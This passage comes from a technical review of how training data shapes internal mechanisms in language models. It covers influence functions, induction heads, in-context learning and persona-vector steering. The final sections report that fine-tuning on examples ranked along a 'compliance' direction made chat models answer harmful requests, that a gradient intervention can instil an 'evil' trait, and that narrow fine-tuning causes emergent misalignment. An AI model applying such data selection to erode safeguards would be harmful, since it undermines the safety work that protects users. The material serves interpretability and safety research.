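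Mechanistic attribution also requires a component to score. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) note in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* that nobody knows the circuit in advance for behaviours such as flattery or misinformation. They instead fit a simple statistical model that predicts the behaviour from internal features, then estimate how each training example changes that model.

### Why an example's influence changes during training

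An influence score is usually a single number per example, but the same example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measures influence at many checkpoints to find out when this happens. The standard formula is unreliable partway through training because it assumes that the network has reached a minimum of the loss. It also requires the inverse of H, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some directions, as it usually is in neural networks.

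They used a Bayesian influence function instead. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, which is higher for settings that fit the data better. To explore the posterior near a checkpoint, the researchers repeatedly changed the weights at random, while also pulling them towards lower loss and back towards the checkpoint. For each altered copy of the network, they recorded the loss on example z and the quantity of interest, f. Then

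influence of z on f = −covariance(loss on z, f)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose z is an example about dogs and f is the loss on an example about cats. If the copies with lower loss on the dog example also tend to have lower loss on the cat example, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. Giving the dog example more weight would therefore lower the loss on the cat example.

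This formula explains why influence can peak when a network changes from one solution to another. Suppose that a share p of the copies use the old solution and the rest use the new one. The difference between the two groups adds this term to the covariance of the losses on examples i and j:

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on i) × (change in loss on j)

If the new solution lowers both losses by 1, the term is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and about 0.05 when 95% of the copies are in one group. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the influence during the transition. The sign can also change because the two losses are related differently under each solution.

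Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example initially helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. It hindered that learning later, when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds.

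They then retrained the network many times, each time removing the dog example for only 100 epochs. Removing it starting around epoch 3,000 hurt the learning of cats most, and starting around epoch 6,000 helped most. These times match the extremes of the measured influence. For sparrows, the critical time was earlier. The team measured each effect only during the 100 epochs of removal, so the test shows when the example affects current learning, but not whether removing it briefly changes the finished network.

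To test timing in a language model, the researchers increased the loss on some tokens instead of removing data. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and, for 500 steps at a time, quadrupled the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pattern. All runs started from the same parameters and used the same data order.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 to 500, or 1,000 to 1,500 | Later or unstable formation |
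| 2,000 to 2,500 | Formation much as in the ordinary run |
| 4,000 to 4,500, or 5,000 to 5,500 | Earlier formation, from about step 5,000 instead of 7,000 |

The extra weight helped when the measured influence between these tokens was rapidly becoming more negative, meaning that learning one of them increasingly helped with the others. The exact steps may not apply to other runs, since the experiment used only one starting point, but the harm from early weighting shows that adding more of the data a mechanism clearly depends on can do harm.

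Chen, Luo and Pan found that high-influence sequences from different periods work equally well, but they always used the replacement text at the same point in training. Lee and colleagues instead varied when the model received the extra weight. Both results can hold if suitable text is available throughout training but the network can make good use of it only at certain times.

Influence that changes during training is also a problem for methods that add up an example's influence over the whole run. If an example helps in the first half and hurts in the second, the total may be close to zero even though the example shaped both halves.

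### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Influence functions estimate an example's effect on a mechanism. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the problem by calculating which change in the data should produce a desired change in the mechanism.

The method uses a quantity called a susceptibility to measure how each component responds to each piece of text. For a component C, it varies only C's weights and records how much the average loss rises. Averaged over the posterior, this rise indicates how much freedom C's weights have. The susceptibility of C to a token is minus the covariance between the rise and the loss on the token, relative to the average loss. It estimates how C's average rise would change if the data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

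The susceptibilities form a table, χ, with one row per component and one column per token. Let dh be a small change in the weight of each token in the data, and dμ the resulting change in the measurements. Then

dμ = χ dh

To find the data for a desired change, they solve the equation in the other direction:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Many different changes in the data can have the same effect on a component, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest. For example, if one component has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two tokens, and the goal is to raise its measurement by 1, adding 0.25 to the weight of the second token alone would do it. The pseudoinverse gives 0.12 and 0.16 instead. These also raise the measurement by 1, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, but the total change is smaller, with a length of 0.2. If no change in the data can reach the target exactly, the pseudoinverse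 gives the change that comes closest.

All of this describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas ordinary training moves a single set of weights along one path. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes how researchers in this field connect the two, by treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model and studying the network through it. Steering a training run requires the further assumption that training tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence for this but say it remains a hypothesis. Lee and colleagues call the same link the main theoretical gap in their work.

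Wang and Murfet first tried the method on induction heads, in a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers and no MLP layers. In the table of susceptibilities for its 16 heads, the second-strongest pattern linked tokens that complete a repeated phrase to the heads of the induction circuit. According to the equation, raising or lowering the weight of those tokens in the loss should strengthen or weaken the circuit. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting.

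With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form in runs of around 20,000 steps, well past the point at which they usually form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The extra weight applied throughout training, including the later steps in which Lee and colleagues found that it helps.

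This result qualifies the claim that data affect only the timing of induction heads. A model still forms these heads without any particular tenth of its training sequences, because the rest contain plenty of repetition. But the heads hardly form at all if training stops rewarding nearly all predictions that complete a repeated phrase, so repetition is close to necessary for the circuit.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the equation itself. Earlier research had linked the pattern to induction, and anyone who understood induction heads could have guessed which tokens to change. Lee and colleagues chose similar tokens with a simple rule about repeated pairs. The calculation also took around 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or restricting the method to critical periods of training.

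### Steering a model towards one of two algorithms

The second experiment is a harder test, because the right data were not obvious in advance. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. A model can learn the correct rule, Nested, or a shortcut, Equal-Count, which checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training data left out every string on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules gave perfect training accuracy. The models were then tested on the omitted strings, scoring near 1 if they followed Nested and rejected them, and near 0 if they followed Equal-Count and accepted them.

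Predicting which rule wins requires one result from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. Its local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. A solution has a low λ if the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. When solutions A and B fit n training examples equally well, the posterior prefers the one with the lower λ, by odds of roughly

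n^(λ of B − λ of A) to 1 in favour of A

With 1,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds are about 32 to 1. A researcher who wants to steer a model away from one solution therefore looks for examples that raise that solution's λ but not the other's.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of 30 trained models to 1,024 strings and compared the models that had learned each rule. The strings with the largest differences fell into two recognisable types:

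- "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". The measurements predicted that these would raise λ for Nested and so favour Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))()". These should raise λ for Equal-Count and so favour Nested.

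Both rules reject strings of both types, so adding these strings gives no evidence about which rule is right. The researchers generated thousands of strings of each type, substituted them for some of the incorrect strings in the training data, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
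| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes had the predicted effect on which rule the models learned. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings had a smaller effect, perhaps because they were already more common in the original data.

The explanation held up in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" strings raised λ for Nested and left it nearly unchanged for Equal-Count, as intended. The "almost equal" strings should have raised λ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for both rules, more so for Nested. They made the correct rule easier to represent instead of making the shortcut harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which is exact only for very small changes in the data, may not hold for changes as large as theirs. The method chose data that worked, but a researcher who looked only at the final scores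 would have wrongly concluded that its explanation was also correct.

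## Testing whether induction heads lead to in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in both large and small language models. Other researchers have since tested this by ablating heads and by changing the loss or the training data, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured different abilities or asked different causal questions.

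### The hypothesis and its first evidence

For large models, the original evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time. The stronger evidence came from small models, where Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture and also ablated induction heads in attention-only models with up to three layers. The ablations made in-context learning worse, but they don't show that a large model needs its induction heads or that other abilities develop from them.

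The answer also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss late in a text with the loss near its beginning. Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples of a task and then a new case. Some few-shot tasks are extractive, meaning that the answer is somewhere in the prompt, as when the model has to name the first of three listed words. Others are abstractive, meaning that the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in training, as when it completes "Peru: Lima, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" with "Nairobi". An induction head copies tokens from the prompt, so it could solve some extractive tasks almost directly but could help only indirectly with abstractive ones.

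### Function-vector heads

The main rival explanation involves function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head in four steps:

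1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Take prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate it.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Record how much the model's score for the correct answer rises.

A high-scoring head can therefore provide the information that identifies the task when the prompt does not. In most of the models, summing the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserting the sum a third of the way through the network restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

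Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, and in most models function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove function-vector heads, which encode the task.

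Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without allowing for this and found, as earlier studies had, that ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. They then ablated induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than 1 billion weights, few-shot accuracy fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Accuracy still fell substantially when they ablated function-vector heads but spared the top induction heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-weight model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

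The result was the opposite on the late-versus-early loss. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

Two features of the design favour function-vector heads. First, the researchers chose these heads by their effect on few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. They used separate tasks for choosing heads and for testing them, but all were few-shot tasks, so the function-vector heads were already known to affect this kind of problem. Second, the test does not ablate heads that score highly on both measures. If such a head helps with a task because it attends in the induction pattern, its effect is still attributed to function vectors. Ablating the whole head would not show which behaviour mattered, because it would remove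 both.

### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Ablating heads in finished models doesn't show whether induction heads were necessary earlier in training. To look for signs that they were, Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and function-vector heads, which carry task information, at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

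They offer two explanations. Induction may be a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that a head learns first and a more effective one later replaces. Or these heads may do several things at once, so that their induction scores fall as more of their attention goes to other functions. The stepping-stone explanation doesn't explain function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. If the useful ability is instead a mixture of induction and something else, that doesn't easily explain why ablating those same heads does so much harm.

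Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about step 1,000, long before function-vector heads were strong. Some other mechanism must have produced that early improvement, and induction heads are an obvious candidate. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads depend on them.

### Training without a reward for copying

HAPAX is the closest experiment so far. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues released it in November 2025 and expanded it in 2026 as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. The method leaves the training text unchanged but leaves some tokens out of the loss:

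loss = average of −log p(token), over tokens that form a new pair with the token before them

If "public static void" occurs twice in a program, the second "static" and "void" do not count towards the loss, because the pairs "public static" and "static void" have already occurred. The second "public" still counts if the token before it is different. The model still reads the repeated text, but training does not reward it for continuing the repetition.

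Şahin and colleagues chose this indirect method after more direct ones had failed. Models still learned to copy in some way as long as copying helped them predict the training data. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to fetch the same information from a neighbouring position, so it could still copy. When they reset the weights of every head whose induction score passed a threshold, a model with 160 million weights formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

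They then trained two models with 1 billion weights each for 19,900 steps on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which left out 31.7% of the tokens. To test copying, they gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to predict. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

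Leaving out almost a third of the tokens could slow learning in general, so a control model left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens in each text. At step 5,000, copying accuracy was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for HAPAX. Copying accuracy therefore fell because of which tokens HAPAX left out, not how many. The control run stopped at step 5,000, so it provides little evidence about abilities that develop later.

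### What happened to abstractive tasks

Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples, and a model can score well by repeating a label it has just seen. They therefore ran a second evaluation in which no example had the same answer as the new case. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

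| Tasks | Normal, standard | HAPAX, standard | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

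Some tasks showed much larger losses than the averages suggest. In the standard evaluation, the HAPAX model was significantly worse than the normal model on nine tasks. It scored 17.4% against the normal model's 64.6% on judging sentiment, 5.6% against 32.7% on sorting news stories by topic, and 1.4% against 23.9% on naming a musician's instrument. When the answer was excluded from the examples, HAPAX was ahead on all three, and the normal model kept a significant lead on only two tasks. Its lead was small on multiple-choice questions about common sense. On putting a word into capitals, it scored 78.2% against HAPAX's 59.0%, perhaps because the answer spells out a word already in the prompt.

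Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the normal model's standard score comes from copying labels. This is probably right, but the second evaluation has the opposite bias, because it favours a model that tends to avoid labels already in the prompt. The sentiment task has only two possible answers, so excluding the correct one leaves five examples that all have the wrong one. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% on this task, more than twice its standard score, although the examples had become less informative. A model that had learned to avoid words already in the prompt would improve in the same way.

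The tasks on word forms and translation are the best test, because their answers rarely repeat and the two evaluations give nearly identical scores. The HAPAX model did better on all eight of these tasks where the difference was significant. On past tenses, for example, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model. Results were similar for models with 2.8 billion weights, whose average accuracy on all 34 tasks in the standard evaluation was 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it.

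The timing is also evidence against the idea that in-context learning depends on induction heads. In two more pairs of 1B runs with different random seeds, the normal models' late-versus-early score peaked at step 1,600. Accuracy on abstractive tasks, with repeated answers excluded, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose at the same time in both kinds of model. Yin and Steinhardt did not exclude repeated answers in this way, so the early rise they saw in few-shot accuracy may have come partly from copying labels.

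These results do not show that induction heads are useless or harmful for abstractive tasks. HAPAX averages the loss over the remaining 68.3% of tokens, so each counts almost 1.5 times as much. This gives more weight to predicting new material, which abstractive tasks require, and could hide a small drop in performance from weaker induction heads. Leaving out random tokens does not test this, because it removes both new and repeated material. A better control would give new tokens the same extra weight but still reward copying.

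A stricter version of HAPAX also left out tokens that closely resemble earlier ones, such as "National" with and without a leading space. Copying accuracy ended 89% below normal. On the abstractive tasks, this version averaged 10.9% in the standard evaluation, well below the normal model, and 12.8% with the answer excluded, slightly below the normal model. It left out 52.5% of all tokens, so its lower accuracy on these tasks could come from weaker copying or from the loss of other useful training.

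### Late-token scores mostly measure copying

The HAPAX models also show why the late-versus-early loss can be misleading. Şahin and colleagues computed it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, so a higher score means the model gains more from the extra context. In the normal model, this score jumped early in training. In the HAPAX model, it fell during training, even as accuracy on abstractive tasks rose.

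They then recomputed the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from earlier in the text. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared and the two models' scores no longer differed significantly, so the jump had come mainly from copying. This makes sense because almost a third of the tokens complete a pair that has already occurred, and a token late in a text has more earlier pairs to match.

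This bears directly on the experiments with influential training examples, in which in-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan describe this as direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Their measure of in-context learning was

score = loss at token 500 − average loss over the first 50 tokens

where a more negative score is better. The formula differs slightly from the one in the HAPAX study, and averaging over the first 50 tokens also brings in the very first words, which any model predicts badly because it has almost no context. But it is still a comparison of late and early loss, and copying improves it in the same way.

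The experiment is good evidence that data which strengthen induction heads also make a model better at predicting later text. It isn't evidence about abstractive tasks, and it doesn't establish that the improvement came through the chosen head. The same repetitive text could teach other components to copy, and Chen, Luo and Pan accept that hidden common causes remain possible. Recomputing their score on tokens that cannot be copied would show whether anything beyond copying improved.

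### Adding practice at copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) increased the reward for copying instead of removing it. Its method, Bi-Induct, inserts short artificial snippets into ordinary training text. A forward snippet is 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in the same order, so an induction head can predict the repeat. A backward snippet repeats the tokens in reverse. The training has three versions, which use forward snippets, backward snippets or a mix of both.

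In the main runs, the chance of inserting a snippet before each ordinary passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training, averaging 25%. In a preliminary test of snippet lengths, the chance started at 25%. Sabry and Belz trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. They gave every version of a given size the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

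At the two smaller sizes, induction activity appeared in earlier layers and in slightly more heads with snippets than with natural text alone. At 1 billion weights, however, the model trained on natural text alone had stronger early peaks and 12 heads with a measurable induction score, compared with six in the forward-snippet model. The paper's conclusion that snippets reliably increase induction activity therefore holds only for the smaller models.

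Few-shot accuracy did not improve consistently at any size. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the 0.5B model scored 9.6% with natural text, 7.8% with forward snippets and 10.4% with the mixture. The table gives the results for the 1B models.

| | Natural text only | Forward snippets | Backward snippets | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks | 24.2% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 24.3% |
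| Accuracy on 19 simple tasks | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |
| Relative change on the simple tasks after ablating induction heads | −19.5% | −14.5% | −12.9% | −8.7% |
| The same after ablating random heads | −4.0% | −2.6% | +0.7% | −4.0% |

Practice at copying did not help the 1B model even on extractive tasks. On the ten of the 19 simple tasks that ask for an item from a list in the prompt, the model averaged 20.3% with natural text and 16.4% with forward snippets. On the other nine, the averages were 19.8% and 13.8%. Copying random strings in order may be too narrow a skill to help a model decide which item to copy. Training on less natural text may also have hurt performance, since every model trained with snippets was worse at predicting ordinary text.

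The ablations suggest that models trained on natural text alone relied more on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that producing a mechanism is different from making a model depend on it, and suggest that early snippets may have created several heads that could replace one another. The evidence is clearest in the models with 1 billion weights. In the 0.13-billion-weight model trained on natural text, ablating random heads raised the score by 17%, so differences of that size can easily be noise.

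The ablation was also less selective than it sounds. They describe it as removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, but each layer has at most 24 heads, so 2% rounds up to one head. In the 1B models, they therefore removed one head from each of the 30 layers, including layers where even the highest-scoring head had an induction score near zero.

### Where the results still conflict

The results conflict much less when copying tasks are separated from abstractive ones. The evidence is largely consistent that induction heads help a model predict repeated text, and that this accounts for most of the sudden gain in late-token prediction. The experiments also support a role for copying in extractive tasks. The HAPAX model correctly named the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model. Bi-Induct doesn't contradict this, because an ability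 can depend on induction heads without improving when a model has more of them.

The ablation results for few-shot tasks look harder to reconcile. Sabry and Belz found that removing induction heads from a 1B model reduced its accuracy by almost a fifth, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found little effect in models above that size. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablation, and more than half of their tasks were extractive. Repeating their ablation with function-vector heads left intact, and reporting extractive and non-extractive tasks separately, would show whether the findings still conflict.

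The importance of induction heads may also depend on the architecture, so results from standard transformers may not carry over to models that reuse their layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with two others of the same depth. One began with few layers and gained more by duplicating them during training, and the other applied some of its layers twice. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot performance and late-token prediction more in these two models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads also remained important.

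The conflict is about how abstractive in-context learning forms. If it required the sudden appearance of strong induction heads, the HAPAX models should have failed to learn it or learned it late. They learned it without delay, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis for the simple tasks tested. Function-vector heads also formed in these models, and abstractive tasks still depended on them. So if induction heads help function-vector heads form in ordinary training, they need not be numerous or strong to do so.

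HAPAX did not remove induction completely, so it remains unclear whether abstractive learning needs induction heads at all. In the normal 1B model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point placed more than 80% of their attention on the token that an induction head should copy. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it took 1,800 steps to develop. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the strongest induction pattern, six lowered the score of the correct token, compared with two in the normal model. The HAPAX model's copying accuracy was about a seventh of the normal model's at step 5,000 and about a third by the end of training. Some induction was therefore present while abstractive learning developed, and one strong head and several weak ones might have been enough to support it.

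Şahin and colleagues tested one explanation for what remained. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining fragments into words, so training with HAPAX still favors them. Later heads might then use their output without any reward for copying. The researchers took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that now scored highest were also among the top five in the finished normal model. The HAPAX model had the same starting weights, and two of its three highest-scoring heads at the end of training also scored higher after the insertion.

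The starting weights therefore seem to give certain heads a slight tendency towards induction, which becomes visible once previous-token information is available. The effect is small, and the test inserted everything the layer had computed. Repeating the test with the previous-token head removed from that layer would show whether previous-token information was responsible. In any case, a method that changes only the loss may never remove induction completely.

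The answer also depends on what counts as an induction head. The standard score uses exact repetitions of random tokens. Concept heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens, developed about equally in both models. Someone who counts them as induction heads could say that HAPAX suppressed only the most literal kind.

The saved HAPAX checkpoints, one for every 100 steps, could help narrow the question without another training run. A researcher could trace the induction scores of the finished model's function-vector heads back through training. If most of these heads never had a raised score, that would be strong evidence against the stepping-stone account. If most had passed through a weak induction stage, the next experiment would be to prevent those heads from attending in the induction pattern during training, then check whether function-vector heads still formed and whether the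 model had found another way to copy.

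## Intervening on internal directions during fine-tuning

Most of the training experiments so far started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has finished its main training and continues training it on a small set of new examples. Such a model can already flatter a user or play a villain, so the new data may strengthen an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. Researchers then have to identify which mechanism was strengthened. Fine-tuning runs are also short, which makes them easy to repeat. One experiment described below took 147 updates, compared with 143,000 for a full Pythia run.

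For a trait such as flattery, researchers usually intervene on a direction in activation space instead of on particular heads.

### Finding the direction for a trait

A direction is a vector v with one entry for each number in the residual stream. If v has length 1, the product h · v measures how far an activation h extends along it. The usual way to find the direction for a trait has four steps:

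1. Ask the model the same questions twice, with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions to avoid it.
2. Keep the answers that a second model judges to have followed the instructions.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens in each set of answers.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

This recipe, from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, can fail if the model refuses to act out the trait. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" direction from Qwen3-4B, but nearly all of the model's 1,000 answers were refusals. The direction they got separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it (adding it to the model's activations) produced incoherent text. The researchers obtained a working direction by recording Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers written by another model.

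Trait directions exist long before fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) extracted directions from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final directions was only about 0.3. They conclude that later training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses each trait. Steering can't establish that, because a model may respond to an early direction but normally produce the trait by other means. Removing the direction during later training would be a better test.

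### Projecting training data on a direction

The same vector can help predict what a dataset will teach. For each training example, the researcher computes

score = (mean activation on the training answer − mean activation on the model's own answer) · v

If the training answers average 5 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 2, the score is the difference, 3, and training on the data should make the model more flattering.

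*DataShield* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't need to generate the model's own answers. It ranked training examples along a direction for compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made two chat models much more likely to answer harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked preserved their safety. As with influence scores, a useful ranking does not prove that the direction mediates the effect, since the top examples may share other features.

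*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides stronger evidence by intervening on the source of the data. A "teacher" model fine-tuned to prefer cats generated training data for a "student" model, which picked up the preference. When the researchers ablated the teacher's cat direction during data generation, the student did not pick up the preference, which shows that the direction affected what the student learned from the data. Ablating a cat direction in the trained student removed over 80% of its preference, but that result only concerns the direction's role in the finished model.

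### Adding a direction to prevent a trait

*Persona Vectors* also introduced preventative steering, which adds the trait's direction to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. A simple model shows why making a network more evil during fine-tuning can stop it from learning to be evil, odd as that seems.

Let s be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, starting at 0, and suppose the training data call for a total of 1. If the researcher adds an amount ε, the loss is

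L = ½(s + ε − 1)²

Training moves s towards 1 − ε, where the loss is zero.

| Amount added during training | Amount the weights learn to produce |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 |

With ε = 1, the added vector already provides the shift needed to fit the training data, so the weights don't need to change. With ε = 2, the shift is too large, and training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. If the direction is subtracted instead, training compensates by strengthening the trait in the weights. Unlike clamping, this method shifts the activation by a fixed amount but still lets it vary.

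Grant and colleagues tested preventative steering while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's evil score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 63.3 after steering at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With a random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector, the score stayed at 98% of its value after ordinary fine-tuning, so the lower scores were not due to the model learning to behave badly only when any extra vector was present.

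The measurements mostly fit the simple model. Before training, the gradient pushed activations towards evil, and adding the vector at strength 2 reversed the push. After training, the ordinary model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards evil, and the steered model's had moved 7.0 units away. But the steered model still scored 33.3, so this direction does not account for the whole trait.

At strength 2, the vector raised the loss from 3.70 to 3.97, so the common explanation that it accounts for the trait in the data, leaving less error to learn from, can't be complete. In the simple model, too, adding more than is needed to fit the data can raise the loss while still preventing the trait.

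The most direct evidence that the evil direction plays a role in forming the trait comes from runs in which Grant and colleagues changed only the gradient, without adding a vector. Over one epoch on malicious data, forcing the gradient's component along the evil direction to point away from evil lowered the score from 90.0 to 0.5. On harmless data, forcing it towards evil raised the score from 0 to 97.7. Forcing the component along a random direction had almost no effect on malicious data. However, deleting the evil component left the score at 89.6, so the model can learn the trait without a direct push along this direction. Forcing the gradient towards evil on malicious data made the model's answers much less coherent.

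### What preventative steering costs

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compares steering during and after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. With steering just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79% when the hallucination direction was added during training, but only 37% when it was subtracted afterwards.

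Steering during training also preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, much as in the original *Persona Vectors* experiments. But MMLU doesn't measure every side effect. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether a model could learn a harmless habit from the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 99.4% capitals, and steering at strength 2 produced 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented the evil trait almost completely but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

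In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding the hallucination direction, and found changes in how the models responded to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72.3% without steering to 4.4% at the highest strength, while the hallucination score stayed above 70%. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers may itself have weakened refusals, so steering may have partly undone that damage rather than made the original model safer. With sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the changes were smaller and inconsistent across benchmarks. In a 14B model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell slightly on another. Each result comes from a single run.

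Hallucination is also where the method most often fails. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. Chen and Arditi's better result may be due to their data, which contained true facts and encouraged hallucination only as a side effect. They also steered at every layer, whereas the other two teams steered at one. Nobody has tested these two differences separately.

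### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions instead of adding them:

h becomes h − (h · v) v

In the simple model, this makes the loss independent of s, so its gradient does not raise s and training must fit the data some other way.

The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on code with hidden security flaws. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code.

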